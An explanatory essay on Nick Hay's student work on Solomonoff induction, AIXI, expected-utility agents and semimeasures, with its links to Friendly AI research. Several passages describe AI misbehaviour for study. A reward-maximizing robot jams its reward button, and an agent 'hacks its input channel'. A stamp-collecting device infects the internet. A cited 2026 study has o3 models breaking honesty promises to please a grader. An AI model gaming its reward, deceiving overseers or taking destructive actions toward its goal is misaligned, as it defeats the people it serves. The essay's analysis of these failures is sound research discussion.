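# Nick Hay's "Universal Semimeasures: An Introduction" and his early work on algorithmic information theory

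## Prediction by weighing programs, and Hay's setting in Auckland, up to 2004

Nick Hay is a computer scientist from New Zealand. As a student at the University of Auckland between 2005 and 2007, he wrote about idealized agents that choose the best possible actions and idealized predictors that learn any pattern a computer program can produce. The university lists the two main works among its research reports, *Optimal Agents* under December 2005 and his master's thesis, *Universal Semimeasures: An Introduction*, under February 2007. Hay went on to a doctorate at Berkeley with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, according to The Org's *Nick Hay*. He later cofounded Encultured AI, a start-up that set out in 2022 to build a platform for AI safety experiments.

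Both student works start from a method of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method treats whatever one wants to predict as the output of an unknown computer program.

### Programs, halting and approximation from below

A program is a list of instructions that can be written as a string of bits. In *Universal Semimeasures*, Hay (2007) supposes that some machine encodes the instruction "output twelve 0's" as 00001100110. Because this string is 11 bits long, flipping a fair coin for each bit would produce it with probability 2^-11, or 1 in 2,048. Any given program of n bits would come up with probability 2^-n. The theory needs only one machine to run these programs, provided that it is universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer when given the right program.

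Some programs finish and some run forever. The program "print 1, then go back to the start" clearly never finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell whether a program will finish. This result is known as the halting problem. Suppose that a program H could examine any program and report correctly, after a finite time, whether it halts. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then loops forever if H reports "halts" and halts if H reports "runs forever". H would be wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

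If a program halts, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it halt, but the fact that a program is still running does not alone show whether it will ever halt.

The same asymmetry separates computable numbers from enumerable ones. A number is computable if a program that always finishes can calculate it to any desired accuracy. It is enumerable, or "lower semicomputable", if a program can approach it from below through an endless series of estimates, with no way of telling how close the latest one is. The usual example is the probability that a random program halts. A computer can approximate it by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^-n to a running total whenever an n-bit program halts. The total rises towards the halting probability and never exceeds it. But anyone who could also tell how much was still missing could solve the halting problem. Once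 the missing part is smaller than 2^-n, no n-bit program that is still running can ever halt, because adding 2^-n would push the total above the halting probability. The halting probability, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin named Omega, is therefore enumerable but not computable.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff had studied physics at the University of Chicago, where, according to an obituary in the IEEE Information Theory Society Newsletter (2011), he discussed inductive inference with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory* dates the first presentation of his results to a conference at Caltech in 1960, and the two parts of the full paper to March and June 1964. One of the paper's four models of induction, given in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), assigns each sequence of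 symbols a prior probability that depends on how long an input a universal machine needs to print it. Solomonoff acknowledged in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented".

The model works like this. Feed a universal computer an endless supply of random bits. The machine reads bits when it needs them and prints symbols as it goes, and a given n-bit program turns up at the start of the input with probability 2^-n. Now suppose that the machine's output so far is the string x. That rules out every program whose output disagrees with x. Of the weight that is left, some belongs to programs that print 0 next and some to programs that print 1 next, and each symbol's share of the weight is its predicted probability. Write M(x) for the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, |p| for the length of program p in bits, and xa for the string x followed by the symbol a. The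 prediction is then a ratio of two sums:

P(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x) = (Σ 2^-|p| over programs p whose output begins with xa) / (Σ 2^-|q| over programs q whose output begins with x)

The sums stay finite because they count a program only up to the bit at which the required output is complete, and ignore longer strings that merely add bits to it. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^-n, so if every string counted separately, each length could add as much as 1 to the total, and the total could grow without limit. Under this rule, no program in a sum is the beginning of another, so the programs correspond to mutually exclusive sequences of coin flips and their weights add up to at most 1. MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* gives a related formula that counts only programs that print exactly x and halt. That formula suits finished strings, while a forecaster also wants to include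 programs that continue their output after x.

Two 64-bit strings from Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic information theory* illustrate the effect of the weighting. One repeats "01" 32 times, and the other looks patternless and presumably has no description much shorter than itself. Coin flips produce either string with probability 2^-64. A universal computer with random input is far more likely to print the first, because a short program can produce it.

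Suppose that on some machine a 20-bit program prints 1 forever. Every run of 1s is the beginning of that program's output, so M gives a run of n ones a probability of at least 2^-20. Coin flips give the same run a probability of 2^-n, which is higher than M's lower bound for runs shorter than 20 and equal to it at 20. At 30 ones the bound is 1,024 times larger than the coin's probability, and at 100 ones it is 2^80 times larger.

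Some rival explanations always remain, but their extra detail makes their programs longer and so lowers their weight. Suppose a 32-bit program prints thirty 1s and then 0s forever, using 12 bits more than the 20-bit program that prints only 1s to specify the number thirty and the change of symbol. After thirty 1s, both programs still fit the data. If they were the only two that did, the predictor would give the next 1 a probability of 2^-20 / (2^-20 + 2^-32), which is 4,096/4,097. The real sums include infinitely many programs, but the predictor can still give the next 1 a probability of one half or less at most 20 times in the entire infinite sequence. Each time it does, the weight of the whole run falls to half or less of what it was, and that weight starts at 1 at most and never drops below 2^-20. The same argument covers any sequence that some k-bit program prints, with k in place of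 20.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see two old maxims in Solomonoff's sum. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest. The sum keeps every program that fits the observations and gives the short ones most of the weight. They even suggest that this solves the problem of formalizing optimal induction.

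That verdict is vulnerable because it depends on the choice of machine: the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Solomonoff's first paper already discussed how far his models were independent of that choice. The standard reply is that any universal machine can run a translator for any other. If the translator takes c bits, every program grows by at most c bits and every weight shrinks by at most a factor of 2^c, so two machines disagree only by a fixed factor. This is enough for sufficiently long sequences, but may not be for short ones. If "print 1 forever" takes 500 bits on some machine, a predictor using that machine may have learned nothing after 50 ones. In a footnote to the thesis, Hay guesses that "sufficiently long" means something like 2^20 bits, about a million, and that a week of weather reports (rainy, sunny, cloudy or snowy) is too short, whereas temperature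 and pressure readings from across a country would probably be long enough.

### Why no computer can run it

Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs print x. Running the programs identifies some of these, but others will have printed part of x and nothing since. No general method can tell whether such a program is stuck in a loop or merely slow, because that method would also solve the halting problem. M(x) can only be approximated by adding each program's weight when its output reaches x, which gives a rising series of estimates. In the 2003 technical report *On the Existence and Convergence*, Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who did most to develop Solomonoff's theory after 2000, described M(x) as enumerable but not finitely computable. The prediction is a ratio of two numbers whose estimates both rise at unknown speeds, so its own estimates may rise and later fall.

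Programs that output x and then nothing more add weight to M(x) but not to M(x0) or M(x1). The probabilities of the next symbol can therefore add up to less than 1, which is why Hay's title uses "semimeasures" rather than "measures".

A second argument shows that no computable predictor can have Solomonoff's guarantee. If one did, a programmer could write a program that uses it to calculate the probabilities for the next bit, prints the less likely bit, and repeats the process forever. If that program has length k, the guarantee says the predictor can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most k times. But the predictor does this for every bit the program prints, which contradicts the guarantee after k + 1 bits.

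Solomonoff did not regard any of this as a practical obstacle. In the abstract of a 2009 paper, included in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff wrote that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". One can stop every program after a fixed time and use the weights collected so far. This gives a computable predictor, so by the argument of the last paragraph there is a simple enough sequence on which it fails at every step. That may not matter in practice, because the sequence is contrived and producing it takes more computing than the predictor uses. Hay takes a more modest position in the thesis, calling the predictors impossible to implement and valuing them as an ideal to approximate.

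Hutter's agent AIXI uses Solomonoff's prediction method to choose actions in an environment that responds to them. It weighs every program that fits its past actions, observations and rewards, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Because AIXI contains Solomonoff's predictor, it is also uncomputable.

### Auckland and the Singularity Institute

Researchers at Hay's university had been working on this kind of mathematics for a decade. The Centre for Discrete Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science (CDMTCS) opened in 1995 with Cristian Calude as its director. Its *1997 Annual Report* lists artificial intelligence and "computability and complexity" among the centre's five main fields, and Chaitin, then at IBM, as a member of the advisory board. The centre was small, with an income of 69,500 dollars in 1997. André Nies of the University of Chicago visited that year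 and wrote a report on Omega numbers with Calude in October. Ten years later, Calude and Nies supervised Hay's thesis.

The centre specialised in enumerable numbers. Its reports include "Recursively Enumerable Reals and Chaitin Omega Numbers", from October 1997, and "Computing 80 Initial Bits of A Chaitin Omega Number", by Calude, Michael Dinneen and C.-K. Shu, from November 2000. Omega is uncomputable, which means that no single method yields all its digits, but researchers can still determine the first few by working out, case by case, whether enough short programs halt.

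Shane Legg's "Solomonoff Induction" was report number 30 in the series, dated March 1997. Hay cites it as an earlier treatment with results similar to those in his thesis. The university in Lugano accepted Legg's doctoral thesis, written under Hutter, in June 2008. Legg also cofounded the AI company DeepMind.

Legg's report also had readers outside universities. A 2011 forum post, *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, used it to check Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that Solomonoff's method does not assume the universe is a computer program. Yudkowsky said the method only competes with every computable way of assigning probabilities to the universe. A human forecaster whose reasoning a computer could reproduce is one of those competitors, so even in an uncomputable world the forecaster can outscore Solomonoff's predictor by no more than a fixed amount. The post describes the claim as correct but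 its proof as tricky, and warns that details such as the difference between measures and semimeasures matter a great deal in the proof.

Yudkowsky had cofounded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. It began in Atlanta, and its founders believed that within a few decades people could build an AI capable of improving its own design. In July 2007 a reporter described the institute's chief goal as ensuring that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans (Reason, 2007). The institute's term was Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used it for an AI whose actions are benevolent, and examined what design such a system would need and how its psychology might differ from a human's.

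Hay's thesis refers throughout to Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Springer published in 2005, the year of *Optimal Agents*. Hutter and Legg commented on Hay's early results at a seminar at Dagstuhl, in Germany, in 2006. In the acknowledgements Hay also thanks Yudkowsky for comments on an earlier version and for discussions that "formed the seed" of some of the more philosophical sections.

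## 2005 to 2007: idealized agents, reward and Friendly AI

Hay wrote about action before writing about prediction. Hay gave a talk called *Optimal Agents* in September 2005 and had written it up as an honours report by December. In it, Hay (2005) complained that nobody had yet defined artificial intelligence rigorously, the way mathematicians had defined computability. A proper definition would settle what a machine with unlimited computing power ought to do. Hay thought that people who could not solve the problem even with unlimited computing power could not solve it at all. Hutter's theory starts from a similar assumption. *AIXIjs*, a browser demonstration of AIXI and its variants, describes them as attempts to work out what rational behaviour would be "if computation weren't an issue".

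Hay regarded AIXI as a first step towards such a definition, and he started from the more basic, informal idea that AI is "making things that achieve what we want".

### Wants as numbers

Hay uses the word *effect* for whatever part of the world somebody wants to influence. For an air conditioner, the effect is the room's temperature over time. In the most general case, it is the state of the universe for the next T years. A utility function U gives each possible effect e a number for how much somebody wants it. Since a choice c rarely fixes the effect for certain, Hay scores it by its expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities:

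E[U | c] = Σ U(e) P(e | c), summed over all effects e

Hay's toy example is a robot that looks for pets and has two actions available.

| What the robot finds | Spider | Nothing | Cat | Turtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Chance under action 1 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Chance under action 2 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0% |

Action 1 scores 10 × 0.60 − 10 × 0.40 = 2. Action 2 scores 5 × 0.80 − 10 × 0.05 = 3.5. The robot should therefore take action 2, although only action 1 can find the turtle, the pet with the highest utility. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the turtle's utility were more than 12.5, action 1 would score higher, even though the ranking of the four outcomes would be unchanged. Hay conceded that humans do not choose this way, so what they want need not maximize any such average. He defended the assumption only as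 a common simplification.

### Planning a whole life in advance

Hay defines an agent as a system that interacts with its environment only through a channel for inputs and outputs. Mathematically, it is a fixed function from all the inputs so far to the next output. Its expected utility depends on the utility function, the probabilities of the next input given everything that has passed through the channel, and the probabilities of the effect given the complete record at the end. An agent is optimal if no other agent has higher expected utility.

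This tells a designer what to look for without saying how such an agent picks its next output. Hay gives the procedure explicitly. Draw every possible future as a tree, which branches on the agent's output, then on the environment's reply, and so on for N rounds. Each leaf is a complete record, and its value is the expected utility given that record. The other values follow by working back from the leaves. Write h for a partial record, hy for that record followed by the output y, and hyx for the same with the reply x added:

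V(h) = the largest V(hy) over all outputs y

V(hy) = Σ P(x | hy) V(hyx), summed over all inputs x

The agent takes the best branch when it chooses an action and averages over the branches when the environment moves, so the structure is called an *expectimax* tree. Hay states that every optimal agent is equivalent to one that evaluates this tree, and that optimal agents differ only where two actions tie.

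Suppose the pet-finding robot has two moves and can use the first to look into the place that action 1 would search. With probability 0.6 it sees a turtle, and action 1 is then worth 10. With probability 0.4 it sees a spider and takes action 2 instead, which is worth 3.5. Looking first is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 7.4, more than twice the value of acting at once. The averaging already accounts for the value of information, so the robot needs no separate rule in favour of gathering it. The drawback is that the tree grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With only two possible outputs and two possible inputs per round, a tree for 50 rounds has 4^50 leaves, or about 10^30.

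### From the general agent to AIXI

The effect, the utility function and the probabilities together define a particular agent. Hay specifies them for a thermostat, whose utility is minus the sum of the squared differences between the actual and the chosen temperature. If the setting is 20 degrees and the readings are 19, 20 and 22, the utility is −(1 + 0 + 4) = −5. Another example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent sees and controls only small regions of the board, but its utility is the number of gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) on the whole board, so its success depends largely on things it never observes.

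AIXI belongs to a narrower class, the reward-based agents of reinforcement learning. Each input x now has two parts, an observation and a number r, the reward. The effect is the sequence of rewards and its utility is their sum. Since the rewards are already in the record, the agent no longer has to infer the effect from anything. All that remains is to predict the next input. An agent that knew its environment exactly could use that knowledge, and Hutter calls this ideal case AIμ. AIXI does not know its environment, so it borrows Solomonoff's weighting, applied to programs that receive the agent's outputs and return its inputs:

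P(x_i | record so far, y_i) = (Σ 2^-|q| over programs q that answer y_1…y_i with x_1…x_i) / (Σ 2^-|q| over programs q that answer y_1…y_(i−1) with x_1…x_(i−1))

Putting these probabilities into the tree gives AIXI's choice at step i:

y_i = arg max over y_i of Σ_(x_i) … max over y_N of Σ_(x_N) (r_i + … + r_N) × (Σ 2^-|q| over programs q that answer y_1…y_N with x_1…x_N)

"Arg max" means the output that achieves the maximum. The dots stand for the alternating layers of the tree, and the last sum is the weight of all the environments in which that future would happen. The formula omits the denominators because they scale every option at step i by the same amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* instead writes the expected reward recursively, as the next reward plus the expected reward after it, averaged over the possible inputs.

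AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all the environment programs that fit its past, giving shorter programs more weight. Suppose it has one round left and only two programs fit. In the first, which is 20 bits long, pulling a lever gives a reward of 1. In the second, which is 22 bits long, pulling it gives a reward of −5. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so the lever's expected reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If doing nothing earns 0, AIXI doesn't pull the lever, even though pulling it is the better action under the likelier program.

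### The objection to reward

Hay did not accept total reward as the measure of success. Even AIμ, which has perfect knowledge of its environment, "isn't optimal by our standards", because people hardly ever want a large number on a machine's input channel. The number helps them only if something in the environment reliably links it to what they care about, such as a human-controlled process for generating rewards. If the link is imperfect, the agent will not in general achieve what they want. Hay called this the "genie problem", in which you get what you wish for rather than what you want.

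Suppose the pet-finding robot's owner presses a button worth 10 units of reward when handed a turtle. One plan finds a turtle with probability 0.6, for an expected reward of 6. Another plan jams the button down, which works nine times out of ten and finds no pet, for an expected reward of 9. A reward-based agent would jam the button, while an agent whose utility function is about pets would give that plan a score of 0. Better prediction would not help the owner, because it would only make the reward-based agent more certain which plan yields more reward.

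A later forum post, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, describes the same failure and warns that, given the chance, such a system would "hack its input channel". An earlier proposal had replaced the sum of rewards with a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations. This is more flexible, but a function of observations still cannot distinguish a good world from one that only appears good.

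Hay also gave a good reason for using reward. An agent can check its predictions of the next input at every step and learn from its errors, but it generally cannot check its judgements about the effect, because it has no direct access to the effect. Reward removes this difficulty by moving the goal into the input. Hay's more general agent keeps the goal in the world, so it must infer from the record alone whether the goal has come about. This is very hard with AIXI's hypotheses, which are arbitrary programs with no common vocabulary. One may track atoms where another tracks patches of colour, so a utility function about turtles has nothing fixed to refer to. Hay's objection to reward is sound, but his framework leaves this problem unsolved, and he listed the choice of effect, utility function and inference rule as research issues.

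AIXI pursues reward by definition, but a trained model can earn high reward without representing reward at all, so how far it pursues reward has to be measured. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and gave them opposite beliefs about what their automated grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

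### Learning what people want

Hay saw no prospect of replacing reward with a utility function written by the designer, because people do not know their own utility function, if they have one, well enough to program it. In the talk, he suggested designing agents that learn it instead. He wanted an optimal solution derived "rigorously and without anthropomorphism", and sketched a possible set-up in which the environment contains another agent, whose utility function the first agent must learn and then carry out.

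Reinforcement learning may look like a way of doing this, since parents also teach children through reward and punishment, but Hay thought it was closer to controlling a drug addict's supply. He added that it is really like neither. The drug comparison still shows that an agent which maximizes reward has no reason to want what the person giving the reward wants.

The talk offers no solution, and others worked on the problem later. Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" examines agents of this kind built on AIXI. According to its abstract, which Tyler (2011) posted to a discussion group, the conditions for designing them well are "in some ways less demanding" than for other designs. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which set up what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot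 are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. Both therefore do better when the human acts in ways that teach the robot and the robot learns by watching.

Hay's sketch has the same two parties and hidden goal as the 2016 game, but in the game the human is also a player and may behave differently because the robot is learning. Hay had been Russell's doctoral student, but the similarity is weak evidence that Hay's sketch influenced the game, because Russell and Andrew Ng had already published on inferring a reward function from behaviour in 2000.

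### The Stamp Collecting Device

Hay also wrote a version for readers without a mathematical background. Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S* quotes "The Stamp Collecting Device" at length, but gives no date or place of first publication. In the story, a stamp collector and AI enthusiast builds a machine that will run for one year, connected to the internet. The machine contains a model of the universe that can predict the data packets the machine will receive and simulate the effects of those it sends. For every possible sequence of packets, the model calculates the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected. The machine then sends the sequence that leads to the most stamps.

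The device is a specific case of the agent in the 2005 talk. The effect is the state of the world at the end of the year, and its utility is the number of stamps. Hay makes one simplification: the device chooses among complete sequences instead of planning a separate response to each possible input, as the expectimax agent does.

The best sequence involves infecting the internet. Hay considers whether the device would realize that the collector had something else in mind, look for a better goal, or be satisfied with 170,000 stamps. He answers that it would not, because its design contains no step at which it questions its goal and no number of stamps at which it stops. The device "is not well understood by analogy to humans". When the collector switches it on, the world ends up filled with stamps.

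In the talk, the genie problem arises because the reward is only loosely tied to what people care about. In the story, it arises even without a reward signal. The device counts actual stamps and has no signal to tamper with, but it still ruins its owner, who wanted many other things besides stamps that the utility function leaves out. Replacing reward with a utility function about the world does not prevent this if the function is incomplete, which strengthens Hay's case for learning the utility function.

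In *The Stamp Collector*, Soares (2015) describes a robot of the same kind that uses its senses to build a model of the world, predicts what each action would lead to, and takes the action with the most predicted stamps. The robot has no reason to tamper with a counter in its own memory, because it predicts that doing so would lead to no additional stamps. Soares uses this example to reject the objection that such a machine really maximizes the counter and would do better to change it. The video series Computerphile used a "deadly stamp collector" in *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2015) to warn viewers against assuming that general AI will resemble human intelligence.

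### Why Friendly AI researchers studied such agents

The stamp story largely explains why people worried about real machines spent time on agents that no computer can run. Someone who has a complete specification of a system can derive what it will do. Without one, people tend to imagine what they would do in its place. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, a character resists this habit when the stars begin to flicker in a pattern. The character objects that even calling it a message presumes too much about the cause, which may not share "the same kind of motivations that might move us".

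The mathematics also separates ability from goals. In Hay's equations, the probabilities represent what the agent knows and the utility function represents its goals, and a designer can change either without changing the other. If the designer reverses the sign of every utility in the pet-finding example, action 1 scores −2 and action 2 scores −3.5. The robot now takes action 1 and heads for the spider, although its knowledge and method of calculation have not changed.

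Yudkowsky made the point in prose in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. In a passage preserved in LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, he imagines someone who reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning leaves out "the necessary intermediate of motive". People make a hopeful version of the same mistake when they suppose that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind, or must at least see that filling the world with stamps is stupid.

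The stamp device is a strong counterexample, because if intelligence means achieving goals, nothing in the definition rules out absurd ones. It is much less informative about which goals the machines people build are likely to have, and most of those machines don't come with a specification from which anyone could read off a utility function. Some researchers of the period tried to connect the idealized agent to real machines. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the Singularity Institute's 2007 summit, Omohundro (2007) used "nature" in the sense of "human nature" and argued that systems able to improve themselves would tend to become maximizers of expected utility, whatever their first design. If he is right, the idealized agent is also a forecast of what such systems will tend to become. His claim is much stronger than anything Hay's equations establish.

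### Agents inside the world

Hay's derivation of the formula for expected utility depends on the sealed channel. According to the talk, the formula follows from the agent's isolation and from a fixed function that determines its outputs. A real computer isn't guaranteed to have either, because it is part of the world it acts on, and its actions may lead someone to cut its power or rewrite its code.

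AIXI cannot properly represent an action that changes how it chooses later actions. Every program in its sum takes the agent's outputs and returns its inputs, and every later layer of the tree assumes that the agent still performs the same maximization. If an engineer connected the output channel of a computable version to its own source code, it would choose its first edit on the assumption that no edit could affect how it makes later choices, and the edited program would probably be useless.

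AIXI has a related difficulty with other agents. It is uncomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of AIXI. In 2003 Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list that this inability to reason about itself would hurt AIXI in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that recognized its opponent as its double could conclude that the two will make the same move, and so cooperate, but AIXI treats the other player as part of an environment separate from itself.

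None of this answers the objection to reward. Even when the model separates the agent from its environment, the process that generates the reward lies outside the agent, so AIXI can already predict the results of tampering with it. It does weaken the argument for deriving behaviour from a specification, because the derivation can fail once an agent's actions can affect its own machinery. Hay listed replacing the agent model, which might repair that argument, as further work.

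Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed one in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents predict their own actions along with their inputs, and so treat themselves as an uncertain part of the universe. An agent's choice is then evidence about what similar agents will do, which allows forms of cooperation that sealed-off agents cannot achieve. Meulemans and colleagues extend this to idealized agents that start from Solomonoff's weighting, and show that these agents can predict one another consistently. The agents still maximize reward, so the genie problem applies to them as it does to AIXI.

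## 2006 to 2007: measuring predictions and matching them to programs

Soon after finishing *Optimal Agents*, Hay turned from choosing actions to making predictions. He presented early results at the Dagstuhl seminar on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Seminar Proceedings, Volume 6051* (2006) gives the seminar's dates as 29 January to 3 February and credits its collected abstracts to several people, including Hutter and Paul Vitányi, whose textbooks Hay's thesis would later depart from.

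### Error in bits

In *Error in Enumerable Sequence Prediction*, Hay (2006) defines the error of a prediction as −log2 of the probability it gave to what happened. A probability of 1 means no error, 1/2 means 1 bit, 1/4 means 2 bits, and 0 means infinite error.

Measured this way, the error on a whole sequence is the sum of the errors on its symbols. This is because the probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If a predictor gives the four symbols that occur probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9, its errors total about 2.6 bits. The probability it gives the whole sequence is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.162, and −log2 0.162 is also about 2.6.

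Hay counts a guess as correct if the predictor gave the right symbol a probability above one half. A wrong guess has an error of at least 1 bit, and no guess has a negative error, so a predictor with a total error of E bits makes at most E wrong guesses. For the predictor above, the limit was two wrong guesses, and it made one. When E = 20, this gives Solomonoff's limit of 20 wrong guesses on the output of a 20-bit program.

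The converse is false. A predictor that always gives the right symbol a probability of 0.6 never guesses wrong, but its total error grows without limit, by 0.74 bits per symbol.

Hay remarks that only the logarithm lets errors add up in this way. Suppose one predictor gives two successive symbols probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, and another gives them 1/4 and 1. Both give the pair a probability of 1/4, so both have a logarithmic error of 2 bits. But their squared errors, (1 − q)^2 for a symbol given probability q, add up to 0.5 and 0.5625. The total squared error therefore depends on the probability given at each step, not just on the probability of the pair.

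### Three demands on a measure of accuracy

The thesis adds an argument for the logarithm that doesn't involve sequences. Hay treats a forecast as an action, chosen for its expected utility, and asks what utility function a forecaster would have who cared only about accuracy. Write q(x) for the probability that forecast q gives to outcome x, and u(q, x) for the score if x happens. Hay makes three demands:

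1. A forecaster whose real beliefs are p gets the highest expected score by announcing p, and only by announcing p.
2. A forecast that gives more probability to what happened never scores lower than one that gives less.
3. The score varies smoothly with the forecast (it is continuously differentiable).

According to Theorem 1.2, the only scores that satisfy these demands have the form

u(q, x) = A log q(x) + B(x), with A > 0.

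Relabelling the outcomes should not affect accuracy, so B must be a constant. Adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number changes no decision, so accuracy can be measured by log2 q(x) and error by −log2 q(x).

The proof first shows that the score can depend only on q(x). If two forecasts gave x the same probability but received different scores, one could alter the lower-scoring forecast very slightly so that it gave x more probability and still scored lower, which breaks the second demand. The proof then uses u′, the rate at which the score rises with q(x). At the best forecast, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot raise the expected score, so p(x) u′ must have the same value A for every outcome. Hence u′ = A / p(x), and the score is A log p(x) plus a constant.

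This last step treats A as a fixed number, which is justified when there are three or more outcomes. The probability of any single outcome determines A, so A stays the same when probability moves between two outcomes and the probability of a third does not change. A series of such moves can turn any beliefs p into any others, so A is the same for all beliefs. With only two outcomes, A could vary with p, because fixing one probability fixes the other and no such move is possible.

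The theorem is false for two outcomes, because the quadratic score −(1 − q)^2, where q is the probability given to what happened, meets all three conditions. If a forecaster believes the probability of rain is p and announces q, the expected score is −p(1 − p) − (q − p)^2, which is highest when q = p. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of −0.21 for announcing 70%, and −0.25 for announcing 50% or 90%.

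Hay took the approach from a 1979 paper by José Bernardo. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) cites Bernardo's result with the condition that there are more than two outcomes, which Hay's version omits. For larger sets of outcomes, *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) defines the quadratic penalty as (1 − q(x))^2 plus the squares of the probabilities given to the outcomes that did not happen. This penalty breaks Hay's second demand. Suppose the first of three outcomes occurs. A forecast of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 has a penalty of 0.50, while a forecast of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 has a penalty of 0.41, even though it gives the first outcome less probability.

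The gap barely weakens the thesis, because Hay's sequences can end. Even someone predicting bits faces three possibilities at each step: 0, 1 or no further symbol.

### Semimeasures and sequences that end

One of Hay's examples generates a sequence by tossing two coins at every step. If the first coin lands heads, write 0. If both land tails, write 1. Otherwise stop. The next symbol is therefore 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the sequence ends with probability 1/4. The probability that it begins with x is

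ν(x) = (1/2)^(number of 0s in x) × (1/4)^(number of 1s in x).

So ν(01) = 1/8, ν(010) = 1/16 and ν(011) = 1/32. The last two values add up to 1/32 less than ν(01). This difference is the probability that the sequence is exactly 01, which is the 1/8 chance of getting that far times the 1/4 chance of stopping there.

A semimeasure is a function ν from finite strings to numbers between 0 and 1. Its value for the empty string is 1, and for every string x, the sum of ν(xc) over all symbols c is at most ν(x). Hay writes ν(x↓) for the difference between ν(x) and that sum. In the two-coin example, the chance of reaching n symbols is (3/4)^n, so the sequence ends with probability 1. For an ordinary fair coin tossed forever, ν(x↓) is zero for every x.

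Hay proves in Theorem 2.12 that the missing probability can always be read as the chance that the sequence ends. Semimeasures correspond one-to-one with ordinary probability distributions over the set of all finite and infinite sequences. Given a distribution, ν(x) is the probability that a sequence begins with x. To get the distribution from the semimeasure, Hay divides a set of sequences into pieces of two kinds, "everything that begins with y" and "exactly y", and adds up ν(y) for the first kind and ν(y↓) for the second.

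The total probability of a set must not depend on how the set is cut into pieces. In the two-coin example, the sequences that begin with 0 have probability 1/2. Cutting them into "exactly 0", "begins with 00" and "begins with 01" gives 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/8, which is also 1/2. Hay shows that any exact division of such a set into pieces of these kinds has finitely many pieces and can be reached by repeating this kind of cut. A standard theorem then extends the distribution to more complicated sets. In the acknowledgements, Hay thanks the mathematician Ludwig Staiger for help with measure theory.

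Hutter's book and the textbook by Ming Li and Vitányi treat a semimeasure as a defective distribution over infinite sequences, and allow the value for the empty string to be below 1. Hay requires it to be exactly 1, because every sequence begins with the empty string, including one that never gets a first symbol. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, traces the underlying idea of distributions over finite and infinite strings to Leonid Levin, who published on them in 1970. Authors still differ over the value for the empty string. Meulemans and colleagues use 1 in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), whereas *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) permits less. The choice makes little difference, since one can raise the value to 1 and count the increase as extra probability of an empty sequence.

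### Death or ignorance

The meaning of the missing probability matters more for agents, because AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are also semimeasures. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as the agent's chance of dying, after which the agent receives no input and takes no action. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent values death exactly as it would value a permanent state with a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if all its rewards are positive, and seeks death if they are all negative, because 0 is then the best total available. This means that subtracting the same number from every reward can change the agent's decisions, which it normally would not.

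Survival also skews what such an agent learns. Take two hypotheses with equal initial weight that predict the same inputs, except that one includes a 10% risk of death in every round. If the agent survives 50 rounds, the dangerous hypothesis has 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of the weight of the safe one, even if it is true. Martin and colleagues prove that in a computable environment AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the real risk. AIXI may still expect to die from an action it has never tried.

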